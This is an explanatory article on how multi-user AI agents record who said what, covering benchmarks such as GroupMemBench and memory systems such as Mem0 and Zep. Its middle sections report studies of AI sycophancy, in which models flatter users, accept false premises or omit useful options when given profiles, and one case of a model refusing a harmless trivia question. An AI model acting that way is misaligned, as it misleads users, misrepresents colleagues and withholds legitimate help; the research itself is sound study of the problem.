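# Speaker-grounded belief tracking: how AI agents remember who said what and answer the person asking

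## What is agent memory, and what changes when several people share one agent?

Speaker-grounded belief tracking means that an AI agent talking with several people records who said each thing and whose belief, preference or decision it expresses, then uses that record when answering each person. These agents are programs built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, and they hold conversations and carry out tasks over weeks or months. Yang, Lai and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Microsoft introduced the term in May 2026 in *GroupMemBench*, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions. They listed it among the properties of group conversation that earlier memory tests did not measure, and explained: "The identity of the message author becomes part of its content".

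The word "tracking" comes from dialogue state tracking, an older task in which a program keeps a running record of what a user wants (a table for four, on Friday, somewhere cheap). Most tests of this skill have one user talking to one program. Song, Choi and colleagues, in *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, took an existing dataset of this type and generated lines for a second user. GroupMemBench extends the problem to long shared histories from four simulated workplaces, each with 6 to 18 participants and 30,000 messages.

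Several companies already offer agents that whole groups talk to. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel in the workplace chat program Slack gets one Claude that everyone there shares, and anyone can pick up the conversation where the last person left off. Anthropic organizes Claude's saved notes by channel, not by person, though a note may well record who owns which task. Anthropic also keeps session transcripts, which show who sent each message. Amazon's household assistant, Alexa+, can recognize people by voice. In Amazon's example, when a family member who has set up voice recognition asks for music, Alexa+ picks songs based on that person's taste instead of what the household as a whole has been playing. In Microsoft Teams, an agent named Facilitator takes notes in meetings and answers questions in the chat. Microsoft advises customers to turn on voice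 recognition when people join from a shared meeting room, because the notes otherwise attribute their remarks to the room.

### Ingestion, retrieval, answering

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Agent memory is a store outside the model that keeps information from past conversations. The alternative is full context, which means giving the model the whole conversation every time somebody asks a question. That works while the conversation is short. GroupMemBench's conversations average 2.7 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerMem-R1*, could run full context on only one of the three group benchmarks they used. That benchmark was *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), a set of 43 simulated group chats that average under 7,000 tokens each.

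Memory works in three steps. The first is ingestion, which writes messages into the store. A system may keep messages verbatim, with sender and time, or it may rewrite them. One way to rewrite them is fact extraction, in which a language model turns the conversation into short, self-contained statements. Mem0, an open-source system, adds, updates or deletes such statements as messages arrive. Graph memory stores people, things or notes as nodes and the relations between them as links, so that a search can follow the links from one node to another. HippoRAG, for example, builds its graph from the entities named in the text.

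The next step, retrieval, selects stored items that may help answer a question. BM25, a keyword method, ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts the query and every stored text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then picks the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Suppose Ben wrote, "Please keep me off Friday shifts." BM25 will find his message for the query "Who can work Friday?" because both contain "Friday". If the query is "Who is around at the end of the week?", it shares no words with the message, so only dense retrieval might find it.

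In the last step, answering, the language model receives the question together with the retrieved items and composes a reply.

Surveys divide the process slightly differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits writing into "formation", which turns raw interaction into candidate memories, and "evolution", which merges the candidates into the store, resolves conflicts and discards what seems useless. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading. What the agent stores shapes its later actions, which in turn determine what it stores next, so one bad entry can do harm for a long time.

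Du also gives a good example of the benefit of rewriting. A user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the system condenses the three episodes into one record that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. This is sensible with one user. In a shared channel, "the user" wouldn't identify anyone, because three different people might have made the corrections, or one person might have made all three while a colleague still preferred the American order.

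### The task, written as functions

Yang and colleagues state the problem in a few lines of notation. A group has $K$ users, $u_1$ to $u_K$, plus the agent. The conversation is a sequence of messages in order of time, and each message is a triple

$$m_i = (a_i, t_i, c_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the author (one of the users, or the agent), $t_i$ the time and $c_i$ the text. Memory starts empty, and the agent updates it after every message:

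$$M_i = f_{\text{update}}(M_{i-1}, m_i).$$

The definition leaves $f_{\text{update}}$ open on purpose. It may append the raw message, extract facts from it or alter a graph. After $T$ messages, some user $u_q$ asks a question $q$, and the agent produces

$$\text{answer} = f_{\text{ans}}(q, u_q, M_T).$$

The answer then joins the conversation as the next message, so it enters memory too, along with any mistake in it.

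The unusual input is $u_q$, the asker. It is redundant when there is only one user ($K = 1$), because $u_1$ asks every question and a simpler function, $g(q, M_T) = f_{\text{ans}}(q, u_1, M_T)$, gives the same answers. Recording who wrote each message is almost as unnecessary, because the user and agent take turns and a message's place in the sequence shows which of them wrote it. Designers of single-user memory could therefore leave out both the asker and the author without consequence.

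With two users the shortcut fails, and one case is enough to show it. Ana has written "my review is on Tuesday" and Ben has written "my review is on Friday." Memory holds both messages. Now let either of them ask "When is my review?" The question $q$ is the same whoever asks, and so is the memory $M_T$. The simpler function $g$ has nothing else to go on, so it must treat Ana and Ben alike, and whichever day it returns is wrong for one of them. A function that also takes $u_q$ can return Tuesday to Ana and Friday to Ben. (The example needs the authors as well. Strip them from the two messages and the store holds a pair of contradictory remarks about "my review", made by nobody in particular.)

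Many questions, such as when a public holiday falls, have the same right answer for everyone. Yang and colleagues point to several reasons the answer can depend on who is asking. Words like "my" and "we" can't be interpreted without knowing who said them, technical terms mean different things to different professions, and the facts most worth retrieving depend on the asker's role and history.

A program can write "Ben asks:" in front of the question instead of passing the asker as a separate input, but this only moves $u_q$ inside $q$. Developers currently have to do something similar. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training format for language models has a single "user" role. When several people write, the software has to pack their messages into that one role, with a name label in front of each. The model receives the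 speaker's identity as ordinary text, and nothing in the format makes the model give it special weight.

The notation also doesn't specify when a system should use the asker's identity, $u_q$. A system could use it before retrieval, by changing "my review" to "Ben's review" and searching for that. Or it could search with the original question and give the model the asker's name only at the end. In the second design, the search may return Ana's message and miss Ben's. The model would then have Ben's name but not the message it needs to answer him.

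The triple also assumes that $a_i$ is known. In typed chat, the sender's account identifies $a_i$, but in speech the software has to work out who is talking. Without voice recognition, it can't do this in the Teams meeting room, so the author field holds the room's name.

### Speaker, holder, subject, asker

A memory must distinguish more people than the author and the asker. Suppose Caro writes in the team channel that Ana thinks Ben is unhappy. Dana sees the message and asks the agent what is going on with Ben. Each of these four people has a different role.

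| Role | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | the person who wrote or said the message | Caro |
| Holder | the person or group whose belief, preference or decision the agent records | Ana |
| Subject | the person or group the statement is about | Ben |
| Asker | the user who puts the current question | Dana |

A faithful answer to Dana is that, according to Caro, Ana thinks Ben is unhappy. If the memory has lost Caro's name, Dana will assume that Ana said so. If it has lost Ana's, the agent attributes the opinion to Caro. If it has lost both, the agent tells Dana as a fact that Ben is unhappy, though neither Ana nor Ben has written about it. If it has mixed up the subject, the agent names the wrong person as unhappy.

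Strictly, the agent has evidence only of what Caro believes about Ana's belief. Researchers use the term nested belief for what one person believes about another person's beliefs or preferences. Nested beliefs also come up with a single user. If a man tells his private assistant that his wife thinks their daughter is unhappy, he is the speaker, his wife is the holder and their daughter is the subject. But a single user is always both the speaker and the person who later asks, whereas these can be different people when several share an agent. All four roles can also fall on one person, as when Ben says he is unhappy and later asks the agent what he said about it.

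The literature has no settled vocabulary for these roles, and few systems give each its own field. Zheng and colleagues give every record a "source", who provides the information, and an "owner", whom it concerns. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", the source is Alice and the owner is Bob. These two fields are enough when the speaker is also the holder. Caro's remark involves three people, so if Caro is the source, either Ana or Ben can be the owner, and the other appears only in the record's text. Another field marks whether a record belongs to a person or to the whole group, since a team can adopt a decision that some of its members dislike. Owolabi recorded both the speaker and the subject of each fact hidden in SocialMemBench's simulated chats.

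*SpatialToM* (2026) studies agents that reason about space from images and keep track of what another agent knows. Each entry in the agent's graph memory has an explicit "belief holder" field, which shows whether the entry is the agent's own current estimate or an estimate of what the other agent believes.

### What "belief" covers

"Belief" has a broader meaning here than in everyday use. It includes factual beliefs (Ben thinks the launch is on May 3), preferences (Ana likes morning meetings) and commitments (Caro has promised to draft the budget). Each belongs to a particular person, so Ana and Ben can prefer different hours without either being wrong. If Ben is wrong about the launch date, the record that he thinks it is May 3 is still correct. An agent that serves the team needs both that record and the actual date so it can answer "When does Ben think the launch is?" as well as "When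 is the launch?"

An entry under Ana's name summarizes what she has written, how she has acted in the conversation, or what others have reported about her. It is not a claim about her inner life, and calling it a "belief" does not imply that the agent itself believes anything. The evidence can mislead, because people are polite, make jokes, and go along with plans they dislike. Much of it is indirect even when it is sincere. Of the 1,091 facts that Owolabi planted in SocialMemBench, 89% come out through behavior, complaint or deflection, and a system that stores only explicit statements would miss them. Many entries in a group memory are therefore inferences, so an agent has reason to keep the original messages to check them against.

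In the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty, a "belief state" is the agent's own summary of past observations, which stands in for a state of the world that the agent can't see directly. Du applies the term in that sense to agent memory as a whole. For a shared agent, it is more useful to define a belief state more narrowly, as the agent's record of what one user believes, prefers or has committed to at a given time. An agent with ten users then keeps ten belief states, in addition to whatever it records about the world.

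These records do not all change together. Under one of the instructions for updating memory in *SpatialToM*, a model revises its record of another agent's belief only when there is evidence that this agent saw or learned of the change. The same rule applies directly in offices and families. If Ana moves the launch to May 10 in a meeting that Ben missed, the agent should correct the launch date at once but leave Ben's belief at May 3 until there is evidence that he has heard about the change.

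## Why should it matter who said something or who is asking?

Ana's and Ben's reviews showed that one question can need two answers. In GroupMemBench, Yang and colleagues claim that the same sentence can likewise call for different changes to memory, depending on who wrote it. Identity matters for at least five reasons.

### Five ways identity changes the record or the answer

Words such as "I" and "my" refer to whoever uses them. In one GroupMemBench question, a compliance officer asks, "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules" for a risk plan. The correct answer is Finance and Data Engineering, because the officer had named those two departments in an earlier message. An IT lead working on the same risk had called for a review by Finance, Data Engineering, quality assurance and the template owners. If the IT lead asked the same question, the longer list would presumably be right. The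 speaker also matters when the agent writes to memory. If Caro writes "I'll draft the budget", a note that reads only "will draft the budget" leaves out who made the commitment.

How an agent should update its memory of a preference depends on who sent the message. Suppose memory records that Ana likes morning meetings, and a new message reads "Afternoons suit me better." If Ana sent it, she has changed her mind and the agent should update her entry, but if Ben sent it, the preference is his and Ana's entry should stay as it was. A memory system built for one user would treat the message as a change of mind in either case, because it assumes that every preference comes from the same person.

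A speaker's authority affects what the agent should record. When the person in charge of a launch writes "The launch is on Tuesday", the message may itself be the decision, so the agent can enter Tuesday as the date. If a visitor writes the same thing, the agent should record at most that the visitor believes the launch is on Tuesday, and should not change the launch date. Authority matters in a similar way for instructions. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes an agent that receives a CEO's order to halt the development of new models and an engineer's request to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The agent should follow the CEO's order.

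Their benchmark gives every simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10. Using one number per person makes scoring easy, but in most workplaces authority depends on the subject. A junior employee who owns a product launch has more authority than a senior visitor over the launch date, but perhaps over nothing else. Authority also covers only what a person can decide. The launch owner can set the date by announcing it, but can't ensure that a late supplier's parts arrive on Monday by saying they will.

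Vocabulary varies between teams. In GroupMemBench's example, "token" means a unit of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design systems. "What is the token limit?" is therefore a question about text length from one team and about access from the other. The reverse also happens, when two roles use different words for one thing: an engineer writes "PPO", the name of a training algorithm, where a manager writes "alignment". A manager's question may then share no important word with the engineer's message that answers it. (None of the systems that the GroupMemBench team tested got half of these questions right, or half of the first-person ones.)

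People also differ in what they already know. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask, "What's new with the launch?" after Ana moved it to May 10 in Ben's absence. Ben needs to hear about the new date, but Ana chose it, so she needs to hear what has happened since. The agent can tell these needs apart only if it tracks what each person has probably seen, as well as what each has said.

### Does the truth depend on who asks?

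One objection is that facts are the same for everyone. Whether a drug is safe or a supplier has shipped the parts does not depend on who asks. An agent that adjusts its answers to the asker could end up telling people what they want to hear, and it could use a detailed record of each person's beliefs to do so. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong.

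A sycophantic agent may confirm a user's false memory of an earlier conversation, which is particularly awkward in a group. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents overuse personal information, has a category for this behavior. Ben might ask, "What time did Ana agree to on Friday?" when Ana never agreed to anything. If a shared agent accepts the premise, it pleases Ben but misrepresents Ana.

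Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, answer the objection by separating what may change from what may not. An agent may tailor the phrasing and complexity of a reply to the user, but its factual content should stay the same. For a shared agent, the list of what may change has to be longer, because the asker also determines what "my" refers to, whose preferences apply and which facts are worth mentioning. One way to fit all this together is to split the answering function into three steps:

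$$q^* = \text{resolve}(q, u_q), \qquad x = \text{find}(q^*, M_T), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{phrase}(x, u_q).$$

When Ben asks a question, the agent first uses his identity, $u_q$, to reword it so that it means the same whoever reads it. For example, "my review" becomes "Ben's review". The agent then finds the answer in memory, and finally selects and words what to tell Ben. Finding the answer doesn't involve $u_q$, so if Ana asks "When is Ben's review?", she should get the same date that Ben gets, provided she is allowed to know it. Questions of taste work the same way. "Which restaurant would I like?" becomes "Which restaurant would Ben like?", which has the same answer whoever asks it.

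This separation is hard to enforce because a language model usually receives the question and the information about the user together, as one text. Akpinar and colleagues tested six models on questions with fixed answers from five existing datasets. They put a one-sentence description of the asker before each question and instructed the models to answer objectively. When the description was irrelevant to the question, Claude Sonnet 3's accuracy on biomedical research questions fell from 40% to 18%. The accuracy of the more capable Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 53% to 44% on the same questions and barely changed on trivia.

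Akpinar and colleagues describe errors in which the model claimed not to know something it had answered correctly without a description of the asker, or objected that the question was outside the asker's field. These were more common than errors that look like flattery. When an asker described as a skilled safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli (Greece), the model declined to help with illegal activities. All six models tested are old now, and newer ones may no longer refuse in this way. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that adding a user profile still reduced more recent models' accuracy by up to 4.3% on arithmetic, common-sense and general-knowledge questions, whose answers don't depend on the user.

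In the last step, phrasing, an agent can also mislead someone by leaving things out. Wang and colleagues combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the options that models had suggested, about 20 per request, and marked the ones that would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options when it had no user profile and 34% when it had one. The omissions varied with traits such as the user's gender, age and physical health. Personalization is meant to narrow the options somewhat, and the people who rated the answers did not find them proportionally less useful. But the missing options had been marked as useful to that particular user, so choosing what is "relevant" to a person is riskier than choosing simpler words.

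### Do stored profiles make models more agreeable?

The best evidence comes from a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). A model should agree with true claims and respect genuine preferences, so the researchers measured inappropriate agreement, in which the model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting or qualifying.

The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user. The messages covered facts, morals, the users' opinions of themselves, their work, and the nature of AI. The researchers labeled each claim in advance, for example as false or contested. They then gave every message to 14 models under 13 conditions, which differed only in what the model read beforehand. Because the messages stayed the same, any change in the answers must come from the added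 context or from chance. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human judges about 92% of the time.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of that user's conversations | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions | +2.42 |
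| Conversations of this user or another, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| Unrelated science and coding questions only | −1.45 |

Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models when the user's own profile came directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a profile does not always have a large effect.

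In this experiment, the user's own profile increased agreement the most, while somebody else's did little to increase it. A shared agent that confuses Ana with Ben will often retrieve the wrong profile, so better speaker tracking could make sycophancy worse unless something else keeps it in check. Part of the difference comes from the design, since the researchers wrote each message with one user in mind and a stranger's profile would seldom be relevant. The users were also synthetic and the messages deliberately tempting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say that the figures show how sensitive models are to profiles, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

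*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study that used real people. The researchers had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and condensed each student's history into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that this person was at fault.

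Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. The profiles raised its rate by 45 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16. The students' full conversations raised these rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of history, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profiles. The conflicts were not the students' own, so the profiles should not have affected who was to blame. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that came with the profiles mattered more than the information about the user.

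Wang and colleagues report larger effects. When they reversed the preference stored in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side. But their sycophancy score measures how far an answer moves toward the user's preferences, compared with a general answer to the same question. It doesn't account for whether the user was right, so it probably includes some adaptation that would be acceptable by the Meta study's standards.

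### What keeps the facts fixed?

The simplest remedy is to have the model consider, before it answers, whether it needs the user's information. Wang and colleagues found that this removed most of the pointless references to users' lives but reduced sycophancy less. On a scale where 100 means no drift toward the user, GPT-5.4-mini scored 99.5 without personal information, 20.3 with a profile and retrieved memories, and 48.0 when it had both but first considered whether it needed them.

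In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the model instead. They trained a detector to recognize from a model's internal activity when the user's history was distorting a factual answer, and then removed the history's influence. Half of their 1,000 test questions require the user's history, and the other half concern facts that should be the same for everyone. For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved history, accuracy on the factual half rose from 9% to 80%, while accuracy on the personal half stayed at about 35%. So a system can, at least sometimes, keep a user's history out of factual answers and still use it for personal ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the team tested it only on small open models.

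Neither remedy changes what the memory contains, and in *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to those contents. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception to an assistant. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often the model chose the user's mistaken option after having answered correctly without any context.

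On moral questions with a broadly agreed answer, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the full conversations and 41.2% of the time with Mem0's notes on the same conversations. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. Mem0's notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. On the moral questions, the rate with Mem0 was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. Zep, a system whose notes seem to keep more of what the assistant said, had a lower rate than Mem0 on the moral questions, at 18.1%.

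This complicates the objection from truth. A memory that records who said what can store a false claim as the user's opinion, next to the assistant's reasons for rejecting it. If those reasons are left out, the model receives only the opinion. The experiments all involve one user at a time, but a team's memory also needs to keep both statements when Ben makes a claim and Ana corrects it.

Bensal and colleagues also tried to get the corrections into Mem0 by relabeling the assistant's messages as the user's, so that the system would extract notes from both. The rate on the moral questions fell from 41% to 20%, but the notes now typically attributed the correction to the user too, as if one person held both views. The researchers consider relabeling too crude for real use and recommend keeping both positions, each attributed to whoever took it.

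## Where do memory systems lose track of the speaker?

A system can distinguish Ben's claim from Ana's correction only if it keeps their names through ingestion, retrieval and answering. Losing a name at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which step failed. Yang and colleagues traced one GroupMemBench question through eight methods and printed what each retrieved.

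### One question, eight methods

The question comes from User_13, a compliance officer who needed people aligned on formatting rules. User_13 had earlier posted a joking progress report about headings and dates that kept changing between documents. The report's last sentence contains the answer: "I need Finance and Data Engineering aligned on the same formatting rules". Three colleagues had written about the same problem: User_7, a data analyst; User_4, an IT lead; and User_12, a second compliance officer.

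The systems that rewrite messages all used GPT-4o mini to do it, and GPT-5 wrote every answer. The differences therefore come mainly from how each method stores and searches messages.

| Method | What it retrieved | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | User_13's message, in second place | Finance and Data Engineering (correct) |
| Dense retrieval | Two posts by User_7 at the top, User_13's message in seventh place | Finance and Data Engineering (correct) |
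| Hindsight | A rewritten note naming User_13, the request and both departments | Finance and Data Engineering (correct) |
| Mem0 | Notes by other people, two of them reduced to a topic label | Legal, Risk and Reporting |
| A-Mem | Three posts by User_7 | None |
| HippoRAG | Two requests by User_12 and one by User_4 | Finance, Data Engineering, quality assurance and the report or template owners, with sign-off from Compliance |
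| MemGPT | Two posts by User_7 and one by User_4 | Seven groups, including the correct two |
| GraphRAG | A summary covering dozens of messages | Finance, quality assurance and Data Engineering |

The question was easy for BM25, which searched the original messages, each with a header that gave the author, role, project phase and time. The question repeats several of User_13's words ("need", "aligned", "formatting rules") and names the phase. Dense retrieval also searched the original messages but ranked the analyst's posts first. It still succeeded because GPT-5 read ten results and found the answer in the seventh.

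Even a small model can rewrite messages without removing the speaker. Hindsight extracts notes from messages and later revises them in a separate "reflection" stage. Its note on this message left out the jokes but recorded that User_13 needed Finance and Data Engineering to agree on the rules.

Mem0 also extracts short statements, and two of the three that Yang and colleagues print have the same text, "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies". Both still have an author label (User_4 on one, User_7 on the other), but the labels are of little use because the statements omit everything the two people said about the problem. GPT-5 then guessed which teams a compliance officer might consult.

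A-Mem links its extracted notes into a graph. The three notes it ranked highest were all by the analyst and correctly labeled. None of them recorded whom User_13 needed, so GPT-5 gave no answer.

MemGPT divides memory into a small working section, which the model always sees, and a large archive that it searches when needed. HippoRAG starts from the entities named in a question and follows the links in its graph to find relevant passages. Both returned other people's messages, and GPT-5 combined the departments named in them into one long list, which included the correct departments but also several that User_13 had not asked for.

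GraphRAG builds a graph of entities, divides it into clusters called communities, and has a language model write a report on each. For this question it returned a report on a "Treasury Management and Compliance Community", but the report didn't contain User_13's request itself.

Yang and colleagues conclude that ingestion decided the outcome before retrieval or answering could affect it. That is reasonable for GraphRAG and probably for Mem0, although they don't show what Mem0 stored from User_13's own message. It fits the other three failures less well. A-Mem kept its author labels, and HippoRAG had passages from the original messages to return. MemGPT stored this archive without any language-model calls, computing only the numerical representations used for search, so no model had rewritten the text. These three systems seem to have stored enough information and then ranked the wrong messages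 first.

The benchmark's wider error analysis has the same ambiguity. Yang and colleagues count a "retrieval failure" whenever the message with the answer doesn't reach GPT-5. This category includes both messages that ingestion ruined and intact messages that ranked too low, which need different fixes.

### Losses during ingestion

Many memory systems attach a user ID to everything they store. Yang and colleagues describe this ID as a partition that determines where a message goes and which store a question searches, but doesn't affect how the system interprets either. According to Mem0's documentation page *Entity-Scoped Memory*, developers tag each write and query with identifiers so that data from different users, agents and apps don't mix. A company with thousands of separate customers needs this separation.

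A team sharing one agent can use such IDs in two ways, and both cause problems. If everybody shares one ID, it doesn't show which member said what. If each person has an ID, Ana's store doesn't contain what Ben wrote, so when she asks what he wanted, the software must first determine that it should search his store. Combining IDs doesn't necessarily help. Mem0 warns that a search requiring both a user ID and an agent ID misses every record its default extraction produces, because none of them has both fields.

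Extraction can also remove the speaker from the text. An earlier version of Mem0's *Group Chat* documentation page gives an example in which three people are choosing software for a website. Alice suggests React, and Bob replies, "I disagree, Vue.js would be better for our use case". Mem0's sample output turns Bob's message into "prefers Vue.js for our use case". Bob's name appears only in a separate ID field, so if a program passes just the text to the answering model, it doesn't show whose preference it is. The text also omits Bob's disagreement with Alice and leaves unclear who "our" refers to.

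While connecting Mem0 to SocialMemBench, Owolabi found that the speaker's name was lost entirely when the test software sent Mem0 one message at a time. The stored notes read "User likes X". Owolabi fixed this before the main test by sending whole sessions. In a real product, a developer might not notice the problem, since the notes look normal until a second user appears.

A better extraction model can't make up for a memory store that has no place to record the speaker. Owolabi replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o in Graphiti, an open-source library from the company Zep that stores conversations as a graph of people, things and dated facts. On questions about who had said something, Graphiti's correct answers rose from 10 to 12 out of 19, but its overall score fell slightly. The sample is small and both models are old, so a current model might extract more.

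Even if the system keeps the speaker's name, it may store the claim under the wrong person. Suppose Nadia writes that Rafe always goes to the pub after long runs. Nadia is the speaker and Rafe is the subject. A system that stores everything under the speaker will find nothing when someone asks about Rafe's habits, and may report that Nadia goes to the pub. If the system stores the claim only under Rafe, Nadia's remark becomes an established fact about him, so the record needs to name both the speaker and the subject.

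According to Owolabi, three of the four systems in SocialMemBench turn "Sarah said X about Mike" into a fact about Sarah or a summary about the group. The three are Mem0, LangMem and Cognee, and all three put everyone's messages into one shared store. LangMem keeps memories in named sections, normally one per user, and consolidates them after each session. Cognee converts batches of text into a graph and also supports search by meaning.

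Summaries also lose individual exceptions to a group's habits. In SocialMemBench, one group of neighbors usually raises issues in the chat before contacting the council, and one test question is whether this applies to everyone. One person is an exception, so a summary that records only the group's habit can't answer the question. Owolabi found this weakness in all four systems. GraphRAG's community reports carry the same risk on a larger scale, since each draws on messages from many speakers.

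### Can a graph merge two people?

A graph memory system must match each name in a new message to a person already in the graph or add a new one. If two people in a chat are called Ben and the system gives them one node, it mixes their preferences together. Every later question about either Ben then draws on the merged record, and the system can't use the name to separate them.

Owolabi blames merging for much of Graphiti's poor performance, especially in groups of 15 or more. The main evidence is that Graphiti scored zero on questions about members who had left. Owolabi's explanation is that Graphiti merged the departed person into another node, and later messages overwrote the facts.

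The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Only ten questions were about departed members, and they came from four of the smallest groups, with 4 to 6 members each, where confusing two people should be least likely. In the largest groups, Graphiti's scores on relationships (0.12) and changed preferences (0.08) were about the same as its averages across all groups. Only its score on exceptions to group habits was clearly lower. Between the small and large groups, LangMem's overall score fell almost as much as Graphiti's (0.040 against 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1), though Owolabi does not claim that LangMem merges people. A count of wrongly merged nodes would be better evidence than test scores.

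In *How Graph Creation Works*, Zep says that when identity is unclear, it would rather keep two nodes for one person than combine two people, so "Sarah" and "Sarah Brown" may remain separate. This applies to Zep's hosted service, which is a separate product from the open-source library. Zep argues that a search will often find both nodes, whereas a wrong merge is hard to undo.

Short names are particularly difficult to match. Zep's *Graphiti Hits 20K Stars! + MCP Server 1.0* explains that Graphiti compares long, distinctive names by their overlapping three-character sequences and accepts a match above a fixed threshold. A four-letter first name contains too little information for this, so Graphiti uses a language model to decide. In a group chat, where people mostly use first names, the model will have to make many of these decisions.

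Developers can now avoid some of the guessing. Zep's *Deterministic entity dedupe and strict ontology extraction* introduces "identity properties", which cause two entities to merge when their values match exactly. An account number or email address would work better than a first name, provided it appears in the data Zep receives.

### Losses during retrieval and answering

Similarity search looks for text on the same topic as the question. It gives no credit to a message for having the right author unless the author's name is part of the text or the software adds a filter. This helps people who write a lot. Suppose User_7 has written $n$ messages about formatting and User_13 has written one, and the search considers them all equally relevant. If it returns $k$ of these $n+1$ messages, with $k$ no larger than $n+1$, the chance that User_13's message is among them is

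$$P = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

If ties were broken at random among ten messages by User_7 and one by User_13, User_13's message would have a 27% chance of being in the top three and a 91% chance of being in the top ten. Real searches don't break ties at random, but the calculation shows why dense retrieval could rank the analyst first and still succeed when it returns ten results.

Returning more results can therefore fix a ranking problem but can't restore information that ingestion removed, which helps tell the two problems apart. When Owolabi raised the number of results from three to ten, the score for search over the original messages rose by 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale. None of the four memory systems gained more than 0.05, which suggests that much of the needed information was no longer in their stores, or at least not in a usable form.

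Retrieving more results also brings in messages from more people. HippoRAG and MemGPT returned messages from User_4, User_7 and User_12 with the senders' names attached, but GPT-5 still treated all their requests as answers to User_13's question. These names prevent the error only if the answering model checks them against the asker's identity.

Adding User_13's name to the question before the search would help, because the search could then match the name to the labels on the messages. The software could also search only User_13's messages. That would work for this question, but not if User_13 had asked what other people needed, so the software has to determine whose messages matter for each question.

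The User_13 example also shows a limit of grading only the final answer. One of the messages HippoRAG found came from User_12, the other compliance officer, who had asked Finance and Data Engineering to weigh in. An agent that confused the two officers and relied on that message alone would have named the correct departments, and the benchmark would have marked that answer correct even though it was based on the wrong person's request.

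### What have Mem0 and Zep changed?

Owolabi tested Mem0 1.0.11, Graphiti 0.28.2, LangMem 0.0.30 and Cognee 0.5.8 in April 2026. Mem0 and Zep have since changed several of the features involved, so those results may not describe their current products.

Mem0's documentation on group chats used to say that Mem0 would detect names in a conversation and use each one as the user ID for that person's memories. The current version of *Group Chat* says that a name serves only as context for extraction and never changes whose profile a memory enters. If a developer submits messages from Alice and Bob together under Alice's ID, everything extracted from them goes into Alice's profile.

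To keep Bob's preferences out of Alice's profile, Mem0 tells developers to submit each participant's messages in a separate call, with that person's ID and a shared session ID. But if the call for Bob contains only his messages, the extraction model receives "I disagree" without the message he was answering. It can extract Bob's preference for Vue.js but miss that he was objecting to Alice's suggestion. The speaker's ID also doesn't identify whom a message is about, so Nadia's remark about Rafe would go into Nadia's profile.

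Mem0's *Collaborative Task Assistant*, a guide for teams, describes a different design. All messages go into one project store, each with its author attached. This keeps the discussion together and treats the author as information about a message, which is closer to what a group needs, but the program still has to use the author's name when it searches and answers.

Mem0 also rewrote its memory software in April 2026, so Owolabi tested an older version. Extraction now only adds facts, and retrieval combines search by meaning with BM25 keyword search and links between entities. Keyword search should help with names and exact phrases, but it can match only the words that extraction kept. Mem0 reports that recall of what the assistant said rose from 46% to 100% in its own tests. If that holds in ordinary use, it would help with the problem Bensal and colleagues found, in which notes kept the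 user's claim but dropped the assistant's correction.

Mem0 added user profiles in September 2026, according to Releasebot's *mem0 Release Notes* (2026). A language model writes each profile by summarizing one user's memories. A current summary of each person could be convenient for a shared agent, but a preference filed under the wrong person will go into the wrong profile.

Zep gives developers more ways to preserve the speaker. *Adding Episodes*, from Zep, explains that Graphiti accepts conversations in the form "speaker: message", and a copy of Graphiti's source code on Glama includes an instruction to extract the speaker along with other important entities. The release notes in *github getzep/graphiti v0.29.1* describe a new rule that facts should link the speaker directly to the person or thing concerned. This version is later than the one Owolabi tested. Without such a rule, Graphiti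 sometimes split a statement into links between background entities and left out the speaker.

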